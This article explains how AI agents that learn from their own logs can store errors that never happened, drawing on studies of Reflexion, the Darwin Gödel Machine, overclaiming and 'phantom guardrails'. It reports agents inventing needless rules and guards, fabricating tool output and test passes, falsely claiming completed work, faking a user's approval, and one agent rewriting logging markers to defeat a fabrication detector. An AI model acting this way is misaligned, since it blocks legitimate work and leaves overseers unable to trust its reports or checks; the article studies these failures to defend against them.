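# How AI agents that learn from their own records can learn from errors that never happened

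## How a self-correction loop works and where a false signal can enter

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment system, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Some agents learn from their own records through a self-correction loop. After a task, the agent or a second model reads the record, decides what went wrong, and changes the agent so that it acts differently next time. The change may be a line in a notes file, an edit to the agent's code, or an adjustment to the model's numerical weights. In each case, a wrong judgement about what happened can affect how the agent behaves later.

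In an invented example, an agent handles expense claims at a small company. On Monday an employee takes a taxi to the airport and back with the same firm, at £40 each way, and the agent correctly pays both claims. That night it reads Monday's log under an instruction to find its mistakes and prevent them. It sees two identical payments, concludes that it paid one claim twice, and adds a rule to its notes to refuse a second claim for the same vendor on the same day. On Tuesday it refuses an employee's genuine return fare because of this rule. When it reviews Tuesday's log, it mistakes the refused claim for a duplicate and counts the refusal as evidence that the rule works.

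The agent reasoned fairly sensibly from a false premise. It did not cheat, no one tampered with its log, and the rest of the loop worked as designed.

### The steps of the loop

Laid out in full, the loop runs as follows.

1. The agent acts. It reads a claim and sends a payment.
2. Software records the run. The record, or trace, holds the agent's messages, its actions, and whatever the tools or the environment returned.
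3. A check detects a failure. It may be a verifier, meaning a check of the outcome that does not depend on the agent's own account (a test run, a bank balance), or it may be a model's opinion of the trace.
4. A model diagnoses the failure, naming a cause.
5. A proposer, the model that reads traces and suggests changes, drafts a correction.
6. An acceptance rule determines whether the correction stays. It might require a better score on some test tasks or a person's approval. Some loops have no such rule.
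7. The agent stores the correction.
8. The agent acts again, with the correction in force.

Many real systems merge several of these steps. In the taxi case, one model detected, diagnosed and proposed in a single reading, and its proposal went into the notes without having to pass an acceptance rule.

A loop's learning signal is any information that indicates something went well or badly and so leads to a change. A fabricated learning signal is one that indicates a failure, cause or success that did not occur, whether or not there was any intent to deceive.

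Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, give the loop a compact formal definition. They describe an agent at time t as a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ). Here θ stands for the model's weights and Σ for everything around the model: prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The survey's word for Σ is "scaffold"; many engineers use "harness" for much the same thing. One round of self-improvement, in slightly shortened notation, is

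Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁…ₜ, Eₜ)

where Eₜ is the learning signal that the agent produces by running on some set of tasks, and U is the rule that turns this signal into a lasting change. The survey counts interaction records, reflections, critiques, verification results and proposed edits all as possible forms of E. These differ a great deal in how far one can trust them. A tool's error message is an observation, while a critique is an opinion about observations. Nothing in the formula separates the two, and U will commit a change on the strength of a false critique as readily as on a true one. Whether the signal is true depends on how the builder constructs E, and on what U demands before it commits.

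### Three places to keep a correction

The simplest place for an agent to store a lesson is a written note. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among three roles, each of which a language model can fill. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. A third model reads the trace, the score and any earlier notes, then writes a reflection, a short text explaining why the attempt failed and what to do next time. The actor reads the reflection before it tries the same task again. Memory holds only the last one to three reflections, and the model's weights never change. On ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds and moves household objects by typing commands, the agent with reflections completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials. Without reflections, the same agent stopped improving after six or seven trials.

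One of the paper's own examples shows how loosely a reflection can fit the facts. The task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent found a mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stood, picked it up, walked to desk 2, and tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. In its reflection, the agent attributed the failure to looking for the mug before the lamp, and recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next trial it went straight to desk 1, again picked up the mug first, then switched on the lamp and succeeded. The useful part of the note was the lamp's location, and the stated cause seems to have contributed little or nothing. A loop that checks only whether the next attempt succeeds would count the whole note as useful.

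A correction can also go into the harness. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code while the underlying model stays fixed. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove the change beneficial. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so the 2025 system uses a benchmark test instead. Each round picks a parent from an archive of existing agents. A separate model reads the log of a task the parent failed, the parent's attempted solution and the results of the official tests, then proposes one improvement. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, and the system runs the resulting variant on the benchmark.

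The rule for keeping variants is looser than one might expect. The archive admits every variant that compiles and can still edit code, including those that score worse than their parents. Scores matter later, in the choice of parents. An agent with score α and n working offspring gets a selection weight of

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

so a fresh agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and a fresh agent that solves 20% has about 0.05. After nine working offspring the stronger agent's weight has also fallen to 0.05, and the weaker one gets its turn about as often. This patience seems to pay. Over 80 rounds the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working variant instead of an archive, the score reached just 23%. On Polyglot, a benchmark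 that covers several programming languages, the full system went from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Those gains are real, but the benchmark measures only whether a modified agent as a whole solves more tasks. It doesn't test whether the diagnosis behind the change was correct. Many of the changes also did harm. Only 51.3% of the agents generated in the SWE-bench run kept the basic ability to edit code.

The third place is the model's weights. In one version, a model answers many problems, judges which of its answers are right, and then trains on the ones it approved. Any wrong answer it approves becomes a training example. A safer version takes the verdict from outside the model. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on traces of its own successes, with the task environment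 deciding what counted as a success. The model's success rate on ALFWorld rose by 23 percentage points.

Where an agent stores what it learns affects how easily people can undo a mistake. They can read and delete a note or revert a code change, but Du (2026) points out in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that knowledge held in weights is hard to audit or delete and expensive to update. Du gives this as the reason most deployed agents keep their memory in stores that people can inspect.

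### Why people build these loops

An agent without memory starts every session from nothing. Du gives the example of a debugging assistant that relearns the layout of a codebase each Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build the previous Friday. It is reasonable to want agents to stop repeating work and mistakes in this way.

There is also good evidence that learning from records can help. Before training any weights, Sarukkai and colleagues gave an agent 18 human-written examples of ALFWorld tasks. The agent then attempted 3,500 training tasks and saved the full trace of each success. At every decision on a new task, it looked up the six most similar saved traces and used them as examples. Its success rate on test tasks rose from 73% to 89%. Most of the gain came early, with the rate reaching 84% after only 100 training tasks. Without saving any traces, an agent using the larger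 GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini reached 88%. The gains on two other benchmarks were smaller, from 55% to 64% on a crafting game and from 75% to 79% on database queries.

This experiment was a favourable case for two reasons. The environment decided what counted as a success, so the agent could not award itself one. The loop also skipped diagnosis. Sarukkai and colleagues discarded failed traces because it is hard to tell which steps caused a failure, so the agent never had to explain its own mistakes. Even then, some of the saved successes harmed later runs, because the agent had succeeded despite poor decisions and later imitated those too.

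Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and rewrites its memory. The company argues that reviewing many sessions can reveal recurring mistakes that a single agent cannot see within one task. It also reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a customer that uses the agents for legal work, but it does not describe the tests. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Dreams*, each review covers up to 100 sessions and writes its results to a new memory store. The process leaves the old store unchanged, so developers can compare the two and discard the new one. They can also let the updates take effect automatically, in which case the quality of the inferences matters much more.

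### Five false premises

A correction is based on a claim about what happened. That claim can be false in at least five ways, and checking for each requires different evidence.

In the simplest kind of false signal, no failure occurred. This happened in the taxi case, and it is not rare. For programming tasks, Reflexion's agent wrote its own small set of tests and treated a failed test as a failed program. Shinn and colleagues later compared those verdicts with the benchmarks' official tests. Of the programs that failed the agent's own tests, 40% were correct on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and 59% were correct on MBPP, a similar set. In those cases, the model was explaining a failure that had not happened. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, an agent that reflected without running tests solved 52%, while the same model answering once solved 60%. The reflecting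 agent could not tell when its code was already right, and kept editing. When the unneeded fix is a new safeguard, *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it a phantom guardrail. It notes that optimisers of this kind are almost always rewarded for making observed failures stop, with no check that a fix was warranted.

Sometimes the failure is real but the agent names the wrong cause. Suppose the expense agent pays the wrong amount for a hotel bill because a currency tool returned last week's exchange rate. If the agent concludes that it misread the receipt, it will read receipts more slowly and keep paying wrong amounts. *Honest Lying* (2026) observes that Reflexion assumes its own diagnoses identify the true cause, and uses the term memory confabulation for false content that an agent stores, retrieves and acts on over several trials. The mug and the lamp were a mild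 instance because the note with the doubtful claim also happened to contain a true and useful fact.

A lesson can also be true but applied too widely. If one hotel sends every invoice twice, a rule against second claims from that hotel is sound, but the same rule for all vendors would block return taxi fares. Some loops encourage broad lessons by design. The Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis prompt, for example, presents a single failed task and asks for an improvement that is not specific to that task or its code repository. This is a sensible guard against memorised answers, but it means that every proposal generalises from one case. The benchmark run that follows gives some protection against changes that are too broad, but a loop that saves lessons to a notes file without such a test has no such protection.

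A success signal may also be false. The payment tool returns "accepted" and the agent records the claim as paid, but the bank rejects the transfer an hour later. If the agent saves that trace as an example of good work, it will repeat the failure to check that the transfer went through. With Reflexion, about 16% of the MBPP programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues consider a false pass worse than a false alarm, because an agent that gets a false alarm may notice that the test is wrong and keep its code, whereas a false pass ends the loop and the agent submits a broken program. They use the difference in false passes to explain why Reflexion beat a single attempt by GPT-4 on HumanEval (91% against 80%) but lost to it on MBPP (77% against 80%).

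Finally, a real failure may go unreported. If the expense agent cannot open an attachment, skips the claim, and leaves it out of its summary, the review finds no error in the log. Du describes a similar case inside memory systems. When an agent moves the wrong record out of its working memory, the answer gets slightly worse, but no error message or log entry records the loss. An unreported failure is not a fabricated one, but it belongs with the others because the loop treats the absence of a reported error as success, so it may keep a bad habit or a useless correction.

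A detector that flags failures more readily will catch more unreported failures and false successes, but it will also send more imaginary failures to the diagnosis step. Reflexion accepted many false alarms in exchange for fewer false passes. That may be the right trade-off when the loop makes a few attempts at one program and then discards its notes, but it looks much less attractive when the notes are permanent.

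### What storage adds to a hallucination

Language models sometimes make false statements, and most of these hallucinations do limited damage. A person reads the answer, perhaps catches the error, and closes the conversation. The error was in what Ren and colleagues call the agent's execution state, the temporary working context that the agent discards when a task ends. A self-correction loop can move the same error into the agent's lasting configuration, where it affects tasks unrelated to the one that produced it.

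Stored errors also tend to prevent their own correction. In Du's example, an agent wrongly concludes that a certain software interface always returns errors when called with a certain parameter, so it stops making that call and never collects the evidence that would correct the belief. The harm grows the longer the agent runs. A bad note may spoil a few steps in a short session, but in a long-running agent it could influence thousands of decisions over several weeks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports a similar effect in AgentDriver, an agent for autonomous driving. When its starting memory contained errors, performance dropped quickly within 500 runs, even though the memory took in no new records.

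Deleting the false note may not stop the error from returning. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle called error reproduction, in which an agent draws a rule from its traces, acts on it, and then draws rules again from the resulting traces. Suppose a manager finds the taxi rule on Wednesday and removes it. Tuesday's log still contains a claim that the agent refused as a duplicate, along with the agent's confident explanation. At the next review, that entry looks like an observed case of double claiming, so the agent has grounds to write the rule again. Two taxi receipts with different times would show that the claim was not a duplicate, but they are available only if the system kept them as well as the agent's account of them.

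## Keeping a record the agent cannot invent or rewrite

The taxi receipts are useful evidence because the agent did not write them. The agent does write much of a trace. Tool calls that actually ran and data that the environment returned, such as a receipt, an error message or a bank balance, are observations if something other than the model recorded them. What the agent wrote about them is narration, which may well be accurate but on its own proves only that the model produced those words.

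Agents blur this difference because a language model produces only text. To use a tool, it writes a request in an agreed format. The harness around the model finds the request, runs the tool and pastes the result into the text that the model reads next. The model therefore reads requests, results and comments as one long document. If it writes a passage that looks like a tool result, that passage joins the document too, and a later reader, often the same model, may be unable to tell it from a real result.

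### The tests that never ran

Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tended to invent tool use when its context grew very long. In the example they print, the model was working on Django, a Python web framework. It wrote a command to run some database tests, then made up output showing that all six had passed in 0.001 seconds, although no command had run. It then marked each test as a pass and explained the implausible speed by claiming that the tests only imitated the database program. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a companion article from Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, reports that the invented log stayed in the agent's context and that the agent later took it as proof that its code changes had passed.

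The researchers then had the system try to stop its agents from inventing tool use. The run lasted 150 rounds, and each new agent attempted three tasks from SWE-bench. Whenever a tool really ran, the agent's code added markers to the log. A separate function searched the model's text for those markers, since a marker there meant the model had imitated a tool call without making one. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for a log free of invented tool use. Only an agent with a clean log could earn a second point, for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

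Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and then tried various remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the model's text when no tool had run. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but without solving the problem. It had replaced the markers with a new record format, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector could no longer recognise an imitated tool call. A comment in the new code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", which a hurried reviewer might mistake for routine tidying.

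This was harness tampering, a change to an agent's own harness that falsifies how it produces or measures results. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection function from the agent while it modified itself, because they saw more tampering when the function was visible. But the agent could still edit the code that wrote the markers. Sakana AI reports that markers disappeared "in some cases", and the paper documents one of these, agent 114, in detail. The researchers caught the change through the archive, which keeps the full lineage of every modification. The company acknowledges that preventing such attempts will take more work.

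### How often agents report things that did not happen

One run on three tasks is too little to estimate a rate, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, but some later models showed the same behavior. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports results for prompts that required a tool the model did not have. Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The earlier models often wrote fake tool calls and results, as if a shell or a database had responded.

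Agents still often falsely report that they have completed long, tedious tasks. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, then compared each final report with the tool record. They counted a file as touched if a tool had returned even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient test, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The combined rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents missed 58% of the planted defects in runs where they falsely claimed completeness, compared with 32% in runs where they touched every file.

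Anthropic's own figures are very different from those of Smyth and colleagues. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, the model's final report contradicted its actions in 0.18% of training episodes, compared with 0.59% for Opus 4.6 in the same environments. Anthropic's classifier flags only clear-cut contradictions, whereas Smyth and colleagues also counted reports that failed to mention a gap, and they designed their tasks to bring out the behaviour. Neither study's figures are a general rate of false reporting. The trend across Anthropic's models is encouraging, but a builder would still need to test their own agent on the kind of work it does.

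OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which a monitor raised low-severity flags on 13.62% of Astra's runs and 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These flags cover overclaimed success as well as other misbehaviour. The card also describes a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra repeated the false claims to a human in response to some follow-up questions, so asking an agent to confirm its own account is a weak check.

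Broken tools lead to another kind of false report. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected faults such as timeouts, locked databases and truncated results into 2,100 runs. The agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 5.5% of runs with DeepSeek-V4, 19.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9% with the small Llama-3.1-8B. The kind of fault mattered more than the model. Agents fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned part of the data without warning, compared with 15.3% when the operating system refused access. In one case an agent received half of the rows, added them correctly and reported the result, $32,000, as total revenue, when the true total was $48,750.

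### Writing the log outside the model

The code that runs a tool should also write the log entry, as the tool runs. The entry should include the tool's name, the arguments it actually received, the complete output, any error and the time. The log should also include the model's text, in a separate field labeled as the model's.

Small choices in the harness can cause or prevent fabrication. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined 13 mostly older models and found that they reported tool results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of traces, depending on the model. Much of this happened because the harness let a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same reply, then accepted the answer without running the tool. Ending the model's turn at the tool request would prevent this. Gurram also shows that a score can be very misleading when it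 ignores the log. On the same 306 traces, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% under a crude text-matching test and 5.6% when a program checked the calls, their arguments and their results.

The harness should also make failures explicit. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents asserted a missing value, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Almost all of the variation was explained by whether the tool's response declared the failure. Kaynar and colleagues found a similar but less consistent pattern, since some of their agents fabricated even after a plain refusal. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes earth-science agents that, when a download failed, filled variables with random numbers under names that suggested model output. The developers' remedy includes a ban on synthetic substitutes. A tool that cannot reach its source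 must return an explicit failure that names the missing piece.

Messages from people need the same care. Anthropic describes a case in which Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval for a destructive operation and supplied a quotation the user had never written. A harness can avoid this by reading approvals from the user's own channel instead of from a field the model fills in. A report from a subagent, a second agent to which the first delegates work, is also less reliable than it looks, because a model wrote it even though it arrives as a tool result. The log can prove that the subagent returned the report, but checking whether the report is true requires the subagent's own tool record.

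Storage should be append-only, meaning that software can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones. A correction goes in as a new entry that refers to the earlier one. File permissions have to enforce this rule, because an agent with access to the disk could ignore a mere convention and edit the file. The logging code also has to sit outside the code that the agent may modify. Agent 114 exploited the lack of this separation. The danger extends beyond self-modifying agents. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2026 security incident in which agents that expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts tried ways of tampering with them.

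### Tying each claim to a tool call

If the harness gives every call an identifier, it can require the agent to cite one for each factual claim in its report. A program then checks that the cited call exists and that its output contains the claimed value. This check is essential because a model can invent an identifier as easily as it can invent a result.

Searching for text that looks fake is not enough to catch invented results. *AgentAM* (2026), a paper on an assistant for metal 3D printing, tested the underlying model without its tools. Of 755 answers, 612 contained invented tool markup, and a guard blocked all 612. Under a more neutral prompt the fake markup disappeared, but 90% of the answers to 505 requests for model outputs still gave predictions, verdicts or recommended settings that no tool had produced.

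Kaynar and colleagues built a more thorough check. Their program extracts the main values in an answer and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool output. For totals and averages, it recomputes the figure from the rows that the tools returned. A model judges only the remaining cases. An earlier version, which only asked a model whether an answer looked fabricated, rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. The full system, in which a stronger model also watches the run after an error, cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Recomputing probably could not have caught the $32,000 total, though, because that was the correct sum of the rows in the log.

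### Replaying a run

A complete log also lets a reviewer reconstruct a run without trusting anyone's summary of it. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes ActiveGraph, an open-source system released with this aim. Most agent software keeps its working state in several places and writes a log alongside. ActiveGraph treats the log as the only source of truth and computes the state from it, a technique known as event sourcing. If Gₙ is the state after n events and eₙ is the latest event, then

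Gₙ = f(Gₙ₋₁, eₙ)

where f is a fixed rule, so the same log always gives the same state. Each event has an identifier, a type, a timestamp, its contents and the name of the actor that produced it. A field called "caused_by" can point to the event that triggered it. Model replies and tool replies have different types, so a reviewer can separate narration from observation with a simple filter.

Language models may answer the same prompt differently each time, so running the agent again may not reproduce the original run. ActiveGraph therefore stores every model and tool reply under a hash, a code computed from the full request. During replay, it finds the matching hash and returns the stored reply without making a new call. In strict mode, it also compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference. A clean replay shows that the recorded replies lead to the recorded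 state, but it cannot show that a tool's reply was correct.

In Nakajima's demonstration, an agent researches three sample companies using prerecorded replies. The run produces 671 events from 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and repeated runs give identical logs. If an agent changes itself, each new rule is also recorded as an event, so a reviewer can find when the rule was added, copy the run up to that point, and see what happens without it. Nakajima argues that this suits self-improving agents but did not build or test one, so the benefit is still a reasonable conjecture. The design also has practical drawbacks, since replay takes longer as the log grows and a tool that sends a payment still moves real money the first time it runs.

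### Reading a log for lessons

The log below is a made-up example covering Monday's two taxi claims. The harness wrote the first four lines, and the model wrote the last two.

| Line | Author | Entry | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harness | Call c1, receipt reader, returned: claim 412, taxi, £40, 06:50 | A receipt with this time exists |
| 2 | Harness | Call c2, receipt reader, returned: claim 413, taxi, £40, 19:20 | A second receipt exists, with a different time |
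| 3 | Harness | Call c3 ran: pay claim 413, £40 | The agent sent this payment instruction |
| 4 | Harness | Call c3 returned: "accepted" | The payment tool accepted the instruction, though the bank may still reject it |
| 5 | Model | "I checked the bank statement and the payment cleared." | Nothing about the payment, since no call to the bank appears |
| 6 | Model | "Claim 413 duplicates claim 412. I paid twice." | Nothing without further evidence, and lines 1 and 2 count against it |

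Lines 1 to 4 can support a lesson, within the limits given in the last column. Line 5 can support a different lesson, that the agent claimed a check it never made, but only if the harness logs every call. Line 6 is a hypothesis to test. If a loop feeds all six lines to a reviewing model as plain text, the model may give the confident sentence in line 6 the same weight as the receipts.

Even a perfect log records only what happened, so it can't establish whether an action was wrong. Lines 1 to 4 would be the same at a company that reimburses return fares and at one that pays for only one taxi a day. At the second company, paying claim 413 would be a mistake, though not the one the model named.

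## Establishing that a failure happened

A log can show what an agent did, but the requirement that makes it a failure has to come from outside the log, such as from an expenses policy, a specification or a test. When nobody supplies a requirement, a model may invent one. In the taxi case, the agent invented "one claim per vendor per day", a rule that a company might have.

The term "phantom guardrail" comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues on when models do this. They needed a setting where nobody could dispute whether a failure had occurred, so they used a small artificial board game whose records a program can check exactly.

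### A game with nothing to fix

The board has 16 squares, in columns A to D and rows 1 to 4. A recorded game is four moves long, and each move is tagged as legal or illegal. Each model in the experiment acts as a proposer. It reads twelve recorded games and picks guards from a menu to put around a separate agent that plays the game. One guard repairs badly written moves, and another blocks moves that leave the board. A third only adds notes to the agent's view of the board. The last blocks a "special-rule violation", with no indication in the menu of which rule that is.

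In the code, that last guard blocks illegal castling. Castling is a chess move in which the king and a rook move together. The program that generates the games can write only a column letter and a row number, so it cannot produce any castling move. Castling appears only if the researchers insert it by hand. The experiment therefore has an oracle, a short piece of code that checks the records and always correctly determines whether the violation occurred.

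Wang and colleagues prepared three sets of games. One contained four illegal castling moves with matching tags. Another contained only legal moves, and the agent never played the same square twice in a game. The third also had only legal moves, but in three to five of its twelve games the agent happened to play the same square more than once, which the rules allow. Five models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families each made 12 attempts on every set, giving 60 runs per set. The prompt explicitly gave them the option of choosing no guards.

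When real violations were present, the models enabled the castling guard in all 60 runs. On the featureless legal games they never enabled it, choosing nothing in 54 runs and only the harmless note-adding guard in the other six. On the legal games with repeated squares, they enabled the castling guard in 15 of 60 runs and gave reasons. GLM-5.1, for example, cited a game in which the agent had played B2 three times and wrote that this broke "the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice". The game has no such rule, and every move the model cited was tagged legal.

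The inserted moves in the real cases carried the label "CASTLE" and a stated reason, so the models might have got those cases right only by matching words. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the labels and described the guard only as a handler for illegal moves that were neither malformed nor off the board. The models still chose it in all 60 runs. Because they could recognise a real violation without the hint, confusion about the options is a less likely explanation for the 15 false alarms.

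### What leads a model to invent a failure

The false alarms depended on three conditions, and removing any one of them brought the count to zero.

One condition was a pattern that resembled a known rule. Many board games forbid moving onto an occupied square, and chess has a rule about repeated positions. To test this, the researchers planted different patterns in exactly four of the twelve games. A repeated square produced 13 false alarms in 60 runs. Moves that shared a column, followed a fixed diagonal or used only the corners produced none in 180 runs. The models enabled the note-adding guard at similar rates for all four patterns, so they probably detected the others too but had no familiar rule to match them to.

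The false alarms also depended on the list of rules being open-ended. When the researchers added a note saying that the tags covered every rule and that there were no hidden rules, the false alarms fell from 15 in 60 to none. The note did not mention guards or suggest doing nothing. In some runs GLM-5.1 still remarked on the repeated squares, but it now treated them as wasteful play.

Finally, the false alarms occurred only when the instruction presupposed failures. The original instruction called the games "failing games" and asked the models for guards that would remove the failures. The neutral version called them "logged games" and asked for the guards that the episodes warranted. This change alone also reduced the false alarms from 15 in 60 to none.

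| Games shown to the proposer | Instruction | Runs that enabled the castling guard |
|---|---|---|
| Real illegal castling | Presupposes failures | 60 of 60 |
| Legal, featureless | Presupposes failures | 0 of 60 |
| Legal, repeated squares by chance | Presupposes failures | 15 of 60 |
| Legal, repeated square planted in four games | Presupposes failures | 13 of 60 |
| Legal, planted column, diagonal or corners | Presupposes failures | 0 of 180 |
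| Legal, repeated squares, rules declared complete | Presupposes failures | 0 of 60 |
| Legal, repeated squares by chance | Neutral | 0 of 60 |

Zero in 60 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, so these changes may not remove the problem entirely, but the effect is large for a single sentence. The taxi review met all three conditions. The agent was told to find mistakes, it had not been given the full expenses policy, and two equal payments to one firm look like a well-known kind of accounting error.

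Some evidence suggests that the same influences exist outside the game. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested a chemistry model by telling it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. It seems to have treated the feedback as an instruction to change something.

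*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports a problem similar to the borrowed game rule in one model's reviews of another's work. It traced 187 of the reviewer's 1,995 false alarms, or about 9%, to what the reviewer had learned in training. Most of these were claims that a feature or tool did not exist, apparently because the reviewer's training had not covered it. The percentage is rough because the study sorted the alarms by keyword and did not validate the sorting.

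### What a loop does with an invented failure

A single bad proposal does little damage if something later rejects it. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran the proposers in a loop of four rounds. Each round, the model saw the games, the guards already in place and their score, then proposed guards to add. The loop never removed a guard. For a set of guards H, the score was

S(H) = games with no failure left after applying H ÷ all games

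When every game is legal, S is 12/12 before anyone adds a guard and stays at 12/12 whatever guard they add. A rule that accepts any change that does not lower the score will therefore accept a phantom guardrail the first time a model proposes one. Deleting the guardrail later would not raise the score either. This is not reward hacking, because the guardrail cannot improve a score that is already perfect.

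Under that rule, 1 of 60 runs had the castling guard after the first round, 8 after the second, 10 after the third and 11 after the fourth. The loop's instruction was neutral, and the prompt showed the perfect score every round. Models therefore invented failures in the loop without an instruction that presupposed one, which they had needed when making a single proposal. Wang and colleagues think that being asked repeatedly to add guards was itself a source of pressure. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had never invented a failure in a single proposal, did so in 5 of its 12 loop runs. GLM-5.1 also did so in 5, down from 11 of 12 in single proposals.

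The researchers estimate an entry rate of 5% per round, from 11 entries in 221 opportunities. If the rate q is constant, the chance that the guard is present after k rounds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

For q = 0.05 and k = 4 this gives 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, close to the observed 11 in 60 (18.3%). The match isn't strong evidence for the formula, because the 5% comes from the same 11 entries. A constant rate would also predict running totals of roughly 3, 6, 9 and 11 affected runs over the four rounds, but seven of the entries came in the second round. Ten of the 11 came from two models. The formula predicts that 64% of runs would contain the guard after 20 rounds, but the true figure could be much lower if some models hardly ever invent the failure.

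A stricter rule, which required every change to raise the score, helped but could still let a useless change through. Wang and colleagues tested it on games that contained real malformed and off-board moves. The castling guard could not pass alone, but in 2 of 60 runs it came in a bundle with the two guards that were needed, and it was kept because the bundle raised the score from 8 to 12.

The rule that worked required the proposer to name, for each guard, one game whose failure that guard would remove, and the oracle checked that game. All 60 runs acquired both real fixes, and none acquired the castling guard. The models still proposed the castling guard. GLM-5.1 cited a game with a repeated square, where the oracle found no violation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro cited a game with a malformed move, which was a real failure but not one that the castling guard could fix. If the oracle had checked only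 whether the cited game contained some failure, it would have accepted that proposal.

Letting the loop delete guards would help less reliably. In a second artificial task, models that were simply asked to look again removed a useless guard 88% of the time, and 94% of the time when they were given an accurate ledger of what each guard had achieved. But the models relied on the ledger more than on their own judgement, and when it wrongly listed a real fix as worthless, they deleted that fix 96% of the time.

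### How far the game result reaches

The headline rate of 25% is an average over very different models. GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 false alarms, Qwen3.7-Max three, DeepSeek-V4-Pro one, and the other two models none. Three models added later produced two false alarms in 36 runs. For anyone building a loop, the relevant rate is that of their own proposer, which on this evidence could be close to zero or above 90%.

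The setting is also a single artificial game with a fixed set of four guards. A proposer that writes free-form code can make many more kinds of mistakes, though it may also have more ways to detect that nothing is wrong. The castling guard had no effect on play, so it only added clutter and running time. A phantom guardrail in a working system can do more harm, as in the case of the refused taxi fare.

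An earlier version of the study shows how hard it is to measure imaginary errors. It concerned prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent will read. Models appeared to build needless defences in 59 of 60 runs. Wang and colleagues nearly reported this result before they found that some of the supposedly harmless text contained real attack strings, so the defences were justified. Another flaw made harmless tool outputs look suspicious. After both problems were fixed, models built defences in 12 of 60 runs when the text contained security words and in 9 of 60 when it did not, a difference that could easily be chance.

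I think the game is good evidence that these conditions can cause invented failures, but weak evidence of how often such failures occur elsewhere.

### How many reported errors are real

Even a fairly good reviewer can report more false failures than real ones if real failures are rare. Suppose an agent completes 100 runs and 5 of them fail. A reviewing model catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the successful runs. On average, it reports 4 real failures (80% of 5) and 9.5 false ones (10% of 95). Only about 30% of the reported failures are real, so an agent that wrote one lesson per report would base about 70% of its lessons on failures that never happened.

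In general, if p is the share of runs that fail, c the share of failures that the reviewer catches, and f the share of sound runs that it wrongly flags, then

share of reported errors that are real = pc ÷ (pc + (1 − p)f)

When failures are rare, the false-flag rate f affects the share of reported errors that are real far more than the catch rate c does. In the example, catching every failure would raise that share only from 30% to 34%, while cutting the false-flag rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 81%. The share also falls as the agent improves. With the original reviewer, 89% of reported errors are real if half of the runs fail, but only 7% if one run in 100 fails. The same reviewer that worked well for an early version of an agent may therefore report mostly false errors later.

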